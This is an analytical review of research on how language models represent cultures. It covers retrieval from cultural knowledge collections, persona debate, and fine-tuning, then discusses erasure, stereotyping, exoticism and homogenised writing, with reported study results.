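Three people rated each pair. The lead in overall quality is 134 ratings to 122, which could easily be chance. The larger lead in specificity, 129 to 110, could also be chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for single replies than for whole dialogues, where a retrieved fact may affect only one or two lines.

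The tests also excluded every situation where the search found nothing above the threshold, so they don't show what happens when the collection has a gap. The ratings can't establish that the replies were correct either, as the doubtful birthday tradition in Japan showed.

When GPT-3.5 got statements from CANDLE instead of MANGO, raters were evenly split, with 46% preferring each version overall. MANGO's larger size made no visible difference here.

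### GPT-3's own sentences didn't help it

Quiz questions have right answers, so testing a model with them avoids the problem of raters who reward invented customs. In a 2023 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 500 multiple-choice questions from quiz websites, such as which colour to wear to a Hindu funeral. The model answered them with no added text, with the two closest sentences from a set it had written about the world's cultures, and with the two closest statements from CANDLE.

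| Subject | Questions | Alone (%) | With its own sentences (%) | With CANDLE's statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drinks | 88 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Behaviour | 125 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Rituals | 135 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Traditions | 152 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 79.6 |
| All | 500 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |

GPT-3 answered 22 more questions correctly with CANDLE's statements, 18 of them on rituals and traditions. It had only seven wrong answers to correct on food and drinks. Behaviour was GPT-3's weakest subject, but CANDLE collected statements about behaviour only for occupations, such as firefighters, so it contained little to help with manners in other countries.

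GPT-3 got eight fewer answers right when given its own sentences, a difference small enough to be chance. The sentences didn't help because a statement about, say, the importance of shoes in China doesn't answer any quiz question. MANGO also consists of a model's own output, but its prompts asked for differences between cultures. A model's writing about a culture can therefore help it later if the first prompt brings out something specific.

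### When the collection contains the answer

Gains can be much larger when the right text is sure to be available. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) used multiple-choice questions on Latin American culture, each based on one of 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, answered 60.2% correctly on its own and 93.4% when the prompt included five passages from those articles.

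This shows how well retrieval can work under ideal conditions, because every question had a passage with its answer. A user who asks about a custom that Wikipedia doesn't cover won't get the same benefit. Poulenard and colleagues point out that Wikipedia under-represents customs passed on orally or through crafts. Of the articles they used, 1,306 are about music and 140 are about crafts.

They also tried breaking the articles into short facts, each linking two things, like the statements in CANDLE and MANGO. With the closest of these facts in the prompt, the model scored 75.6%. Adding a trained network that summarised the facts raised this to 89.7%, still below the score with passages. Breaking a text into separate facts evidently loses some of the information a reader needs.

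*Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) reports the opposite for questions on Indonesian customs. Most models did better with short facts extracted from journal articles than with the passages those facts came from. The two results may differ because journal articles contain pages on statistical procedures, whereas the Wikipedia passages were the source of the questions. Most models also did better when the search used a made-up answer instead of the question, presumably because an answer looks more like the text being searched for.

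### Small gains on quizzes, larger ones in stories

Tonga and colleagues gave smaller models material from their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph, the if-then statements and chains of events they had drawn from GPT-4o. Twelve models with up to 9 billion parameters answered three-option multiple-choice questions about 11 Indonesian provinces and 13 Arab countries. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for questions in English.

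| Addition to the prompt | Indonesian quiz | Arab quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Five MANGO statements | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Five English statements from the graph | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| One English chain | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Five statements in the local language | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| One chain in the local language | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | −3.8 | −4.6 |

The Arab averages combine large gains and large losses. Arabic statements raised one Qwen model from 49.3% to 59.6% but lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 from 57.3% to 42.9%. Without the statements, six of the twelve models scored within two points of guessing, and adding them barely helped. Egypt is the only Arab country in the graph, so the most relevant statement a model could get for a question about Morocco or Oman was about Egyptians. This may have misled models that would otherwise have answered correctly.

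Stories benefited more. Three instruction-tuned models wrote short stories in English on 25 subjects, and two people per country rated from 1 to 10 how accurately each story reflected local customs. These are the averages for the three models.

| Country | No help | With MANGO statements | With a chain from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.6 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Indonesia | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Egypt | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

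A chain about a wedding gives a model facts and a ready-made plot, and the plot is more useful for writing a story than for answering a quiz. But GPT-4o is much stronger than the three models that wrote the stories, and its chains supplied much of the content. A developer with access to GPT-4o could ask it for the story instead. Without a comparison with GPT-4o's own stories, the result is useful mainly to people who have to run a small model.

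### Web search and a curated collection

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues at Google (2025) compared giving models entries from a collection of cultural knowledge with letting them search the web. The collection combined four sources into about 468,000 entries, including Wikipedia summaries, names of dishes and artworks, and customs extracted from TikTok and Reddit. The researchers tested three small models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B. Only Gemini could also use Google search.

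On BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia, search raised Gemini's score from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the collection raised it to 62.9% at best. One question asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia and offered "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini alone chose Real Madrid. With search, it chose "coffee", which is correct because Ethiopian Coffee is a football club. (Some searches may have found the quiz itself, which is public.)

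Gemini also answered this question correctly with some versions of the collection, although none of the retrieved entries mentioned the club. One version supplied only a general text on sport in Ethiopia. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that this text led the model to avoid answers from other countries. A better quiz score therefore doesn't always mean the model was given the missing fact.

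The collection often lacked the relevant fact, and some of its entries were generic, such as the claim that people in the UK commonly import, grow and eat fresh and dried fruit. Another entry describes what people do "in Ho Chi Minh City and Saigon", which are two names for the same city. About a quarter of the customs from TikTok and Reddit are about the United States. Adding generic entries to a prompt can't make an answer more distinctive, and may make it more generic if the model relies on them.

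A different drawback of search is that it can increase stereotyping. In a test of about 4,600 questions, models read a description of a person, such as "a fighter", and chose among four nationalities, one of which people associate with that trait. The only correct response was a question mark, meaning "unsure". Gemini did best with no help and chose the stereotype considerably more often with search. A search for a trait and four nationalities is likely to find pages that connect them, and the model may then treat the connection as evidence.

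The collection includes 6,871 stereotypes, such as one that calls Mexicans unintelligent. Yet across the three models, the best way of using it produced fewer stereotyped answers than giving the models no help. The entries begin with "One stereotype of", a kind of label that most web pages don't put on their stereotypes. The label may have worked as a warning, though the experiment didn't test this.

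### Better quiz scores without better stories

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also turned ten quiz questions into requests for stories, such as one about a group of people eating fruit in Greece. Gemini wrote stories for ten countries on its own, with the collection, and with search. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them.

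Neither method made a significant difference, although the test, with 90 raters, was large enough to detect even a fairly modest one. The researchers distinguish knowing facts about a culture from cultural fluency, which is writing like someone who has lived in it. Retrieval helped with the facts, as the quiz showed, but apparently not with fluency.

The ratings may understate how much the content changed. When asked for a story about a shared meal in Mexico, Gemini named many specific dishes and games with either method, but its unaided story was far more generic. With search, however, it sometimes summarised information about the subject instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down for that. A test that counted specific, correct details might therefore have favoured retrieval, though listing more dishes may not make a story feel more authentic to a Mexican reader.

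In the knowledge graph experiment, quiz scores hardly changed while ratings for stories rose, so either can improve without the other improving much. Unlike the GPT-3 experiment, none of these studies asked for a plain description of a country's food or clothing and had people rate how distinctive it was, so it is unclear how much retrieval would improve the answers that looked so generic in that experiment.

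### Do stronger models still need help?

The models in these experiments are small or old, partly by design. Poulenard and colleagues chose a small model because a strong one might already know most of the answers, leaving little room for retrieval to help. A leading model of 2026 therefore can't be expected to improve as much as theirs did, from 60% to 93%.

The reason for using retrieval also changes as models improve. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, a retrieved statement may mostly help the model recall a fact it already stores, as the statement about tipping did for GPT-3.5. Reasoning can provide some of the same help in these newer models, although it lowered the small models' scores on the Indonesian and Arab quizzes.

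Even with retrieved documents, GPT-5.2 got only modest scores on the harder quizzes, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. It's especially doubtful that MANGO would help a current model, because it would add GPT-3.5's mistakes to the prompt, and the current model might not have made them on its own.

### A debate between five personas

Retrieval needs a collection or a search engine. Tan and colleagues tried to get more balanced answers using only what a model already contains. They had one model play five people: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona answered a question, read the other four answers and revised its own. The model then merged the five revised answers into one.

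The test used 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, none of which named a culture. Eight language models judged whether each answer favoured one culture. With GPT-4o as the writer and questions in English, the share of answers they rated unbiased rose from 47.6% to 57.6% on average. When GPT-4o played several judges from different cultures who voted, the share rose from 69% to 86%.

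The judges disagreed so much that the averages mean little. A GLM model rated 99% of GPT-4o's answers without a debate as unbiased, while a Llama model rated 10% of the same answers that way. DeepSeek-R1 rated fewer answers as unbiased after the debate (21%) than before it (30%). More rounds of debate didn't always help either. With a Qwen model as judge, the share rated unbiased was 53% after one round, 80% after two and 64% after three.

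A bigger concern is that the method may favor generic answers. In the second round, each persona has to look for common ground and turn details of its own culture into general principles. An answer saying that families everywhere share a special meal on holidays would count as unbiased, even though it is generic. Tan and colleagues checked that the merged answers weren't padded by counting the different content words per 100 characters (8.65 with debate, 8.11 without), but this count includes generic words such as "family", "sharing" and "tradition" along with culturally specific ones.

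Some details do survive. In one example, GPT-4o alone had answered with hotpot or roast chicken, and the debate brought in mansaf, a Jordanian dish of lamb and yoghurt, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. People in Amman and Nairobi might well suggest these dishes, so the answer reflects the choice of personas. A caterer from Casablanca and a health worker from Dakar would have produced different "Middle Eastern" and "African" contributions. Five examples may be better than one when a question leaves the culture open, but four of the five personas have little to add when the question is about Jordan. Tan and colleagues don't claim that neutrality is best for every task.

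### Training on cultural statements

*GD-COMET* (Bhatia and Shwartz, 2023) was an early attempt to put cultural knowledge into the model itself, using CANDLE. It started from COMET, a model that predicts what the people involved in an event want or feel. COMET was trained on examples written by North Americans. Given "PersonX eats a dutch baby", it predicted that the person would want to throw up or wash the baby, because it didn't recognise "dutch baby" as the name of a baked pancake.

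Bhatia and Shwartz first trained the underlying language model on 770,000 CANDLE sentences with a combined score above 0.5, and then on COMET's original examples. The new model predicted that the person would feel full and satisfied. Two graduate students from each of five countries rated both models' predictions from 0 to 3.

| Country | Cultural relevance, before | Cultural relevance, after | Stereotype avoidance, before | Stereotype avoidance, after |
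|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.32 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| South Korea | 1.93 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| Iran | 2.09 | 2.27 | 2.31 | 2.38 |
| Indonesia | 2.28 | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.46 |

Cultural relevance rose for every country. Stereotype avoidance rose for four countries and fell slightly for Nigeria. The gains are modest, and the test used only 20 sentences per country.

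The predictions also helped another model answer questions about 328 scenes from films and television. Its accuracy was 58.6% with no predictions, 59.6% with COMET's and 63.5% with GD-COMET's. In one South Korean scene, GD-COMET connected a bow with an apology. Compared with COMET, it raised accuracy by 7.1 points on African scenes and 3.4 on East Asian ones, but also by 3.2 on Western ones, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training in general rather than its cultural content. A version trained on the same amount of ordinary text would have helped to separate the two effects.

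Training on CANDLE without COMET's examples lowered accuracy to 52.7%, below the score with no predictions. The cultural sentences helped only when the model had also learned to draw conclusions about people from a situation.

Bhatia and Shwartz warn that GD-COMET may have picked up stereotypes and gaps from CANDLE. Such flaws are harder to correct in a trained model than in a collection used for retrieval. If a statement about Nigerian weddings in CANDLE is wrong, a developer can delete it so that later searches won't find it, but a model already trained on the statement has no entry to delete and may have to be trained again.

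## What fair description of a culture requires

Retrieval and further training can add statements about a culture to a model's answers, but a developer still has to decide which statements would make those answers fair.

### Harm without a lost loan or job

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction between allocational and representational harms that Barocas and others drew in 2017. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. A page about Laos that mentions only colourful festivals doesn't deny anyone a loan, so any harm it does is representational.

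Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave unfair allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers justified studying stereotypes by imagining a later effect, such as a program that rejects job applications. Blodgett and colleagues consider this justification unnecessary because language about groups itself helps to keep social hierarchies in place. For example, they say that portraying non-white people's speech as deficient helped to justify colonial violence.

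This argument is strongest for demeaning stereotypes. The harm from a bland page is less obvious and probably depends on how many such pages someone reads. A person who has read only generalities about Laos may conclude that there's little to know about the country.

Researchers often call the more severe cases erasure. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) divides erasure into omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where it is shown in only one way.

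### Countries that models leave out

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, measured omission with the words "I live in" and 954 similar prompts. They computed the probability that a model would continue with each of 127 countries, and compared it with the country's share of the English speakers in all 127. They count a country as erased if

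share of English speakers / model's probability > 3

GPT-2 (2019) gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Relative to the number of English speakers in each country, the probability for Canada was about 35 times that for Pakistan. Across ten models from 2023 or earlier, 22 countries met the definition for at least one model, and Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini met it for all ten.

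To measure how severe the erasure is, Schwöbel and colleagues add up over the erased countries

share × log(share / probability)

With natural logarithms, a country that has 10% of the English speakers but a model probability of 1% adds 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23. One that has 0.1% of the speakers and a probability of 0.01% adds only 0.0023, though both probabilities are ten times too low. Omitting a large country therefore adds more to the measure than omitting a small one, because it affects more people.

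GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 when compared with population figures but only 0.08 when compared with how often its training text mentions each country. Lower scores mean a closer match, so it mostly reproduced the imbalance in that text. Further training on the prompts removed most of the erasure in GPT-2, but making a model complete "I live in" with "Nigeria" more often doesn't teach it anything about Nigeria.

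### Cities with one theme

To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Raters marked the themes in each description. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten whose descriptions mentioned the economy most.

Raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities and economic conditions in 20.0%. The economy came up less often in descriptions of cities on other continents. One of the five prompts asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture, so the culture figure for African cities would have been 20% if the descriptions had mentioned culture only when the prompt asked for it.

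Qadri and colleagues also gave PaLM 2, a 2023 model, 280 requests for a city to visit from people with interests such as art, history and museums. No answer named a city in West, East or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or most of the Pacific. Southern European cities appeared in 49% of answers. The only Northern European city the model recommended was London, and it recommended South Asian cities mostly for spiritual journeys.

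A single answer to "I like art. Which city should I visit?" has to leave out nearly every city, and Paris is a sensible choice. Leaving cities out becomes a problem only over many answers. The problem could also become allocational if travellers follow the advice and spend their money in the same few places, though the study didn't measure this.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that researchers who claim erasure need to describe what a better output would have been. Among other things, researchers should specify what is missing, what knowledge the system ought to reflect, and which unjust pattern the output repeats. For instance, a summary can't erase someone's nationality if the original article never gave it. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers and found that few described a better output. They ask why a model's probabilities should match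 the number of English speakers rather than, say, where its users come from. They also infer, from how Qadri and colleagues measured erasure, an ideal in which every country's description contains the same amount of information about culture.

### Jeans and a ceremonial robe

Trying to remedy simplification by rewarding statements that set a culture apart can go wrong, and a theory of human stereotypes suggests why.

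*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from a finding in psychology that people think first of the traits that are more common in a group than elsewhere. Florida, for example, differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of elderly residents, so people think of them first and overestimate how many there are. About 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. Similarly, people picture the Irish with red hair, though only about 10% of them have it.

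Now imagine a country where, on an ordinary day, 80% of people wear jeans and 2% wear a ceremonial robe. Elsewhere the figures are 70% and 0.01%. The ratios are

- jeans: 80 / 70 = 1.14
- robe: 2 / 0.01 = 200

By this measure the robe represents the country far better than jeans do, although forty times as many people there are wearing jeans.

In one version of the model by Bordalo and colleagues, people multiply each true share by a power of this ratio and then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

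believed share = share here × (share here / share elsewhere)^θ / sum of the same product for all types

The number θ determines how strongly the contrast distorts the belief. The table also includes the 18% who wear something else, and it uses an assumed figure of 29.99% for the share who do so elsewhere.

| Clothing | True share (%) | Believed share, θ = 0.5 (%) | Believed share, θ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
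| Jeans | 80 | 67 | 18 |
| Ceremonial robe | 2 | 22 | 80 |
| Something else | 18 | 11 | 2 |

At θ = 1, someone would believe that four in five people wear the robe. This belief has what psychologists call a kernel of truth, because the robe is more common there.

Bordalo and colleagues show that such beliefs can be especially inaccurate when two groups are much alike, because the differences between them then lie in things few people do. Clothing may be an example, since people in many countries now dress similarly on a normal day. Staple foods differ more. Injera is common in Ethiopia but rare outside it and its neighbours, so a writer who picks it for its distinctiveness also describes an ordinary meal.

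Bordalo and colleagues don't discuss language models or ratings of statements, so applying their theory to distinctiveness scores is an inference. It seems reasonable because both the raters' scores and CANDLE's formula compare a country with others, and neither accounts for how many of its own people follow a custom. The plausibility score removes false statements, but a true statement about a robe few people wear can pass.

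However, a list of distinctive statements contains no false claim about frequency. The distortion arises when a reader, or a model writing a story, treats the list as a picture of daily life. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) uses "exoticism" in roughly this sense, to mean presenting stereotypical features of countries in the "Global South" as a default of everyday life. By this definition, a story in which the neighbours wear wedding robes for household chores is exotic, while a sentence about robes at weddings is not. A writer can avoid much of the problem by saying when people wear the robe and how many do.

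There is some evidence that language models exaggerate differences between groups, though it concerns American politics. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on various issues. They compared the answers with the views of each party's supporters, using an equation from Bordalo and colleagues:

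predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.5 gives a prediction of 6 for Republicans.

Models often exaggerated the parties' positions. The questions could explain part of this, because supporters placed themselves while the models placed the party, whose programme may be more extreme than its average voter. But in a comparison that avoids this problem, people who also placed the parties exaggerated less than the models did. Jeoung and colleagues reduced but didn't eliminate the exaggeration with prompts such as one that explained the error first. Nobody seems to have run the same test on food or clothing, where the true shares are harder to find.

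### Standards that conflict

A developer could require a model to be equally accurate about every culture, to be equally specific about each, or to use markers such as "traditional" equally often for each. Coverage could be proportional to population or the same for every culture.

Suppose a model has to write 20 statements about two countries, A and B, and A has nine times as many people as B. The model has plenty of reliable, specific material about A but only two such statements about B. Readers know A's customs but need an explanation in brackets for each specific statement about B. When the reliable material runs out, the model could stop, add generic statements, or add guesses, half of which are right.

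| What the model does about B | Statements, A and B | Correct, A and B | Specific, A and B | Explained in brackets, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds generic statements | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Adds specific guesses | 10 and 10 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Stops after two statements | 18 and 2 | 18 and 2 | 18 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

Generic statements keep the two countries equal in accuracy but not in specificity, and guesses do the reverse. If the model stops instead, every statement about both countries is correct and specific, and the coverage matches the populations, but B gets only two sentences. No row has the same number of explanations for both countries. The model could leave out the explanations for B, which would confuse readers, or add some for A, which would bore readers.

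Some of these conflicts are due to missing knowledge. If the model had ten reliable, specific statements about B, it could give both countries the same coverage, accuracy and specificity. Other conflicts would remain even in a model with complete knowledge.

One of these is the choice between covering cultures in proportion to their population and covering each one equally. Proportional coverage suits requests that don't name a place, but applied strictly it would send about a third of all travellers to India or China. It also makes little sense once the user has named a country, since a question about Tuvalu deserves as full an answer as one about India. Equal coverage depends on what counts as a culture. If the list consists of countries, Tamils have no entry of their own, while Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, gets as much space as India.

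The right amount of variety is also disputed. Dhingra points out that researchers treat variation between a model's answers as an error when the subject is a fact, but treat a lack of variation as erasure or stereotyping when the subject is a group of people. Descriptions of culture involve both facts and groups of people. A model should give the same emergency number for Mexico every time, but it shouldn't describe every Mexican neighbour as eating the same dinner. If a developer rewards only accuracy, the model could keep repeating one safe dish.

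### Writing for outsiders

Most people who ask what Algerians eat are presumably not Algerian, so there is a good case for writing the answer for outsiders. They benefit from learning that harira is a soup, and from reading about what differs from their own country before what doesn't. An answer that assumed an insider's knowledge would be useless to most of them. Guidebooks are written for outsiders too, and few readers take offence.

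The main objection is that outsiders differ in what they already know. A Moroccan reader knows harira but may need to be told what an English Sunday roast is. Models used far fewer markers for English-speaking countries than for many others, which suits American readers better than Moroccan ones.

Shahid describes a similar asymmetry in explanations of politics. Conflicts in the Middle East get cultural explanations, such as "tribal loyalties", while Western ones get structural explanations, such as "partisan polarization". Shahid objects to using cultural explanations only for the Middle East, not to cultural explanations in general.

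This suggests that a model should explain whatever the reader is unlikely to know, whichever culture it comes from, rather than aim for an equal number of markers. If it has no information about the reader, it could explain both the Sunday roast and the harira. The answer would be slightly longer, but it wouldn't treat one country's food as normal and another's as foreign.

The rule doesn't settle what to include. In the robe example, 2% of people in a neighbouring country might also wear the robe. The ratio for the robe would then be 1, and if 70% of people there wore jeans, jeans would be more distinctive. A description that focuses on differences therefore changes with the reader's country, while one that focuses on everyday life can stay the same. A page for strangers probably needs some of both.

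### Indians writing about their own food and festivals

Insiders also use these models, sometimes to write about themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested the effects of this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

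Thirty-six Indians and 29 Americans were randomly assigned to write with help from GPT-4o. Whenever they paused, the model suggested up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key. It received the topic but no information about the writer. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

| Measure | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions (seconds) | 278 | 232 |
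| Average time per text with suggestions (seconds) | 180 | 161 |
| Share of the finished text that came from suggestions (%) | 53 | 42 |
| Texts in which the writer changed a suggestion (%) | 63.5 | 59.4 |

Both groups saved time, and the difference in savings was not statistically significant. But the Indian participants accepted more suggestions and gained less speed from each one. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as lower-quality service. It could also mean that people writing in a second language accept help more readily, including help they don't need.

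With suggestions, the texts also became more alike. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. The significance test treats thousands of pairs as separate observations, although each text appears in dozens of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

In another test, a program tried to tell from a text whether its writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for texts written without suggestions to 83.5% for texts written with them. For the emails, which were leave requests and gave little reason to mention a dish or a festival, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Answering "Indian" every time would have scored 55%, since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. The drop for the emails is good evidence that the suggestions changed more than the choice of subject, although leave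 requests follow a formula and a model can easily give everyone the same one.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing. When only the Indians had suggestions, their texts became more similar to the Americans' unaided ones. But when only the Americans had suggestions, the two groups' texts also became more similar, by about half as much. Texts also became more alike within each country. The evidence that the suggestions made everyone's writing more similar is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made Indians write like Americans.

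People chose similar topics with and without suggestions. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but chance alone would put all three in the suggestions group, which was larger, about one time in five. Christmas was the favourite festival of 12.5% of Indians without suggestions and 13.9% of those with them.

The descriptions changed more, at least in the examples Agarwal and colleagues chose. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family. Another, with suggestions, called it a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would fit Christmas just as well, but also mentioned oil lamps, fireworks and cleaning the house. For biryani, a writer without suggestions described the Malabar style and the pickle and chutney that go with it, while one with suggestions praised its "rich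 flavors and spices". Different people wrote these texts, so the suggestions can't fully explain the differences.

These writers knew their own festivals, so generic phrases in their texts can't come from a lack of knowledge. If the model's suggestions caused those phrases, a model can make even an expert's description more generic. A short phrase that fits any festival is also the easiest suggestion to accept.

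GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and no one has repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. The newer *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) studied texts instead of people, examining 22,350 model outputs based on writing in different varieties of English. On average, the models removed 10.3% of the features that identify a variety, while mostly keeping the meaning. They removed politeness conventions, forms of address and similar features 1.9 times as often as local words. The removal rate varied almost sixfold between models, and a prompt to preserve such features reduced the losses by 29%.

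Neither study tested readers. It remains unknown how much a generic or exotic description changes what people believe about a country, or for how long.

### Who should judge

Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to work with the communities that a system affects and to question who holds power over the system. Much of the evidence on culture comes instead from raters who are easier to reach. For example, the themes in PaLM's descriptions of 50 cities come from 11 professional raters in India, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such raters may lack the local knowledge to judge places so far apart. CANDLE's online raters agreed only weakly.

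Members of a culture can also decide what a description should cover. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used a survey that asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. Software sorted the answers into subjects. The table shows some of the percentages.

| Subject | France | India | Japan | Mexico | Average of nine countries |
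|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and places | 35.7 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Customs | 10.0 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| Food | 14.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| Clothing | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Food and clothing, which researchers often study, make up less than 9% of the answers on average. A researcher who picks the subjects in advance may therefore miss what residents would have put first. The figures don't prove that Indians care little about food, because the word "artifacts" in the question may have led people to think of temples and monuments.

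MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues then compared these priorities with 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models. Descriptions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the priorities less well for countries culturally more distant from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. All three models departed from people's priorities in nearly the same way.

Answer length may explain some of that resemblance. A person who writes one line mentions one or two subjects, but a model that writes several paragraphs can mention almost all of them. The scoring recorded only whether a subject appeared, so long answers would give every subject a similar share, whatever the model emphasised.

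Insiders also hold stereotypes about their own culture. One French participant in the survey listed bread, wine, cheese, the beret, the striped sailor's top, a moustache for men, and a habit of complaining. The list may have been a joke, but a program that collects statements from residents would still record it. Residents may also want outsiders to see the best of their country, or find its most distinctive habits too ordinary to mention.

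The choice of judge should depend on the question. People who live in a country are the best judges of whether a statement is true, how common a custom is, and what a description has left out. Outsiders can judge whether they understood the description and learned anything from it. Judging distinctiveness requires knowledge of at least two places, so someone who has lived in both Vietnam and Thailand can do it better than someone who knows only one. Averaging their scores would hide the most useful results, such as residents finding a description absurd when outsiders find it vivid.

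Residents will still disagree by region, class, caste, age and belief, but a researcher can at least report how different groups answered.
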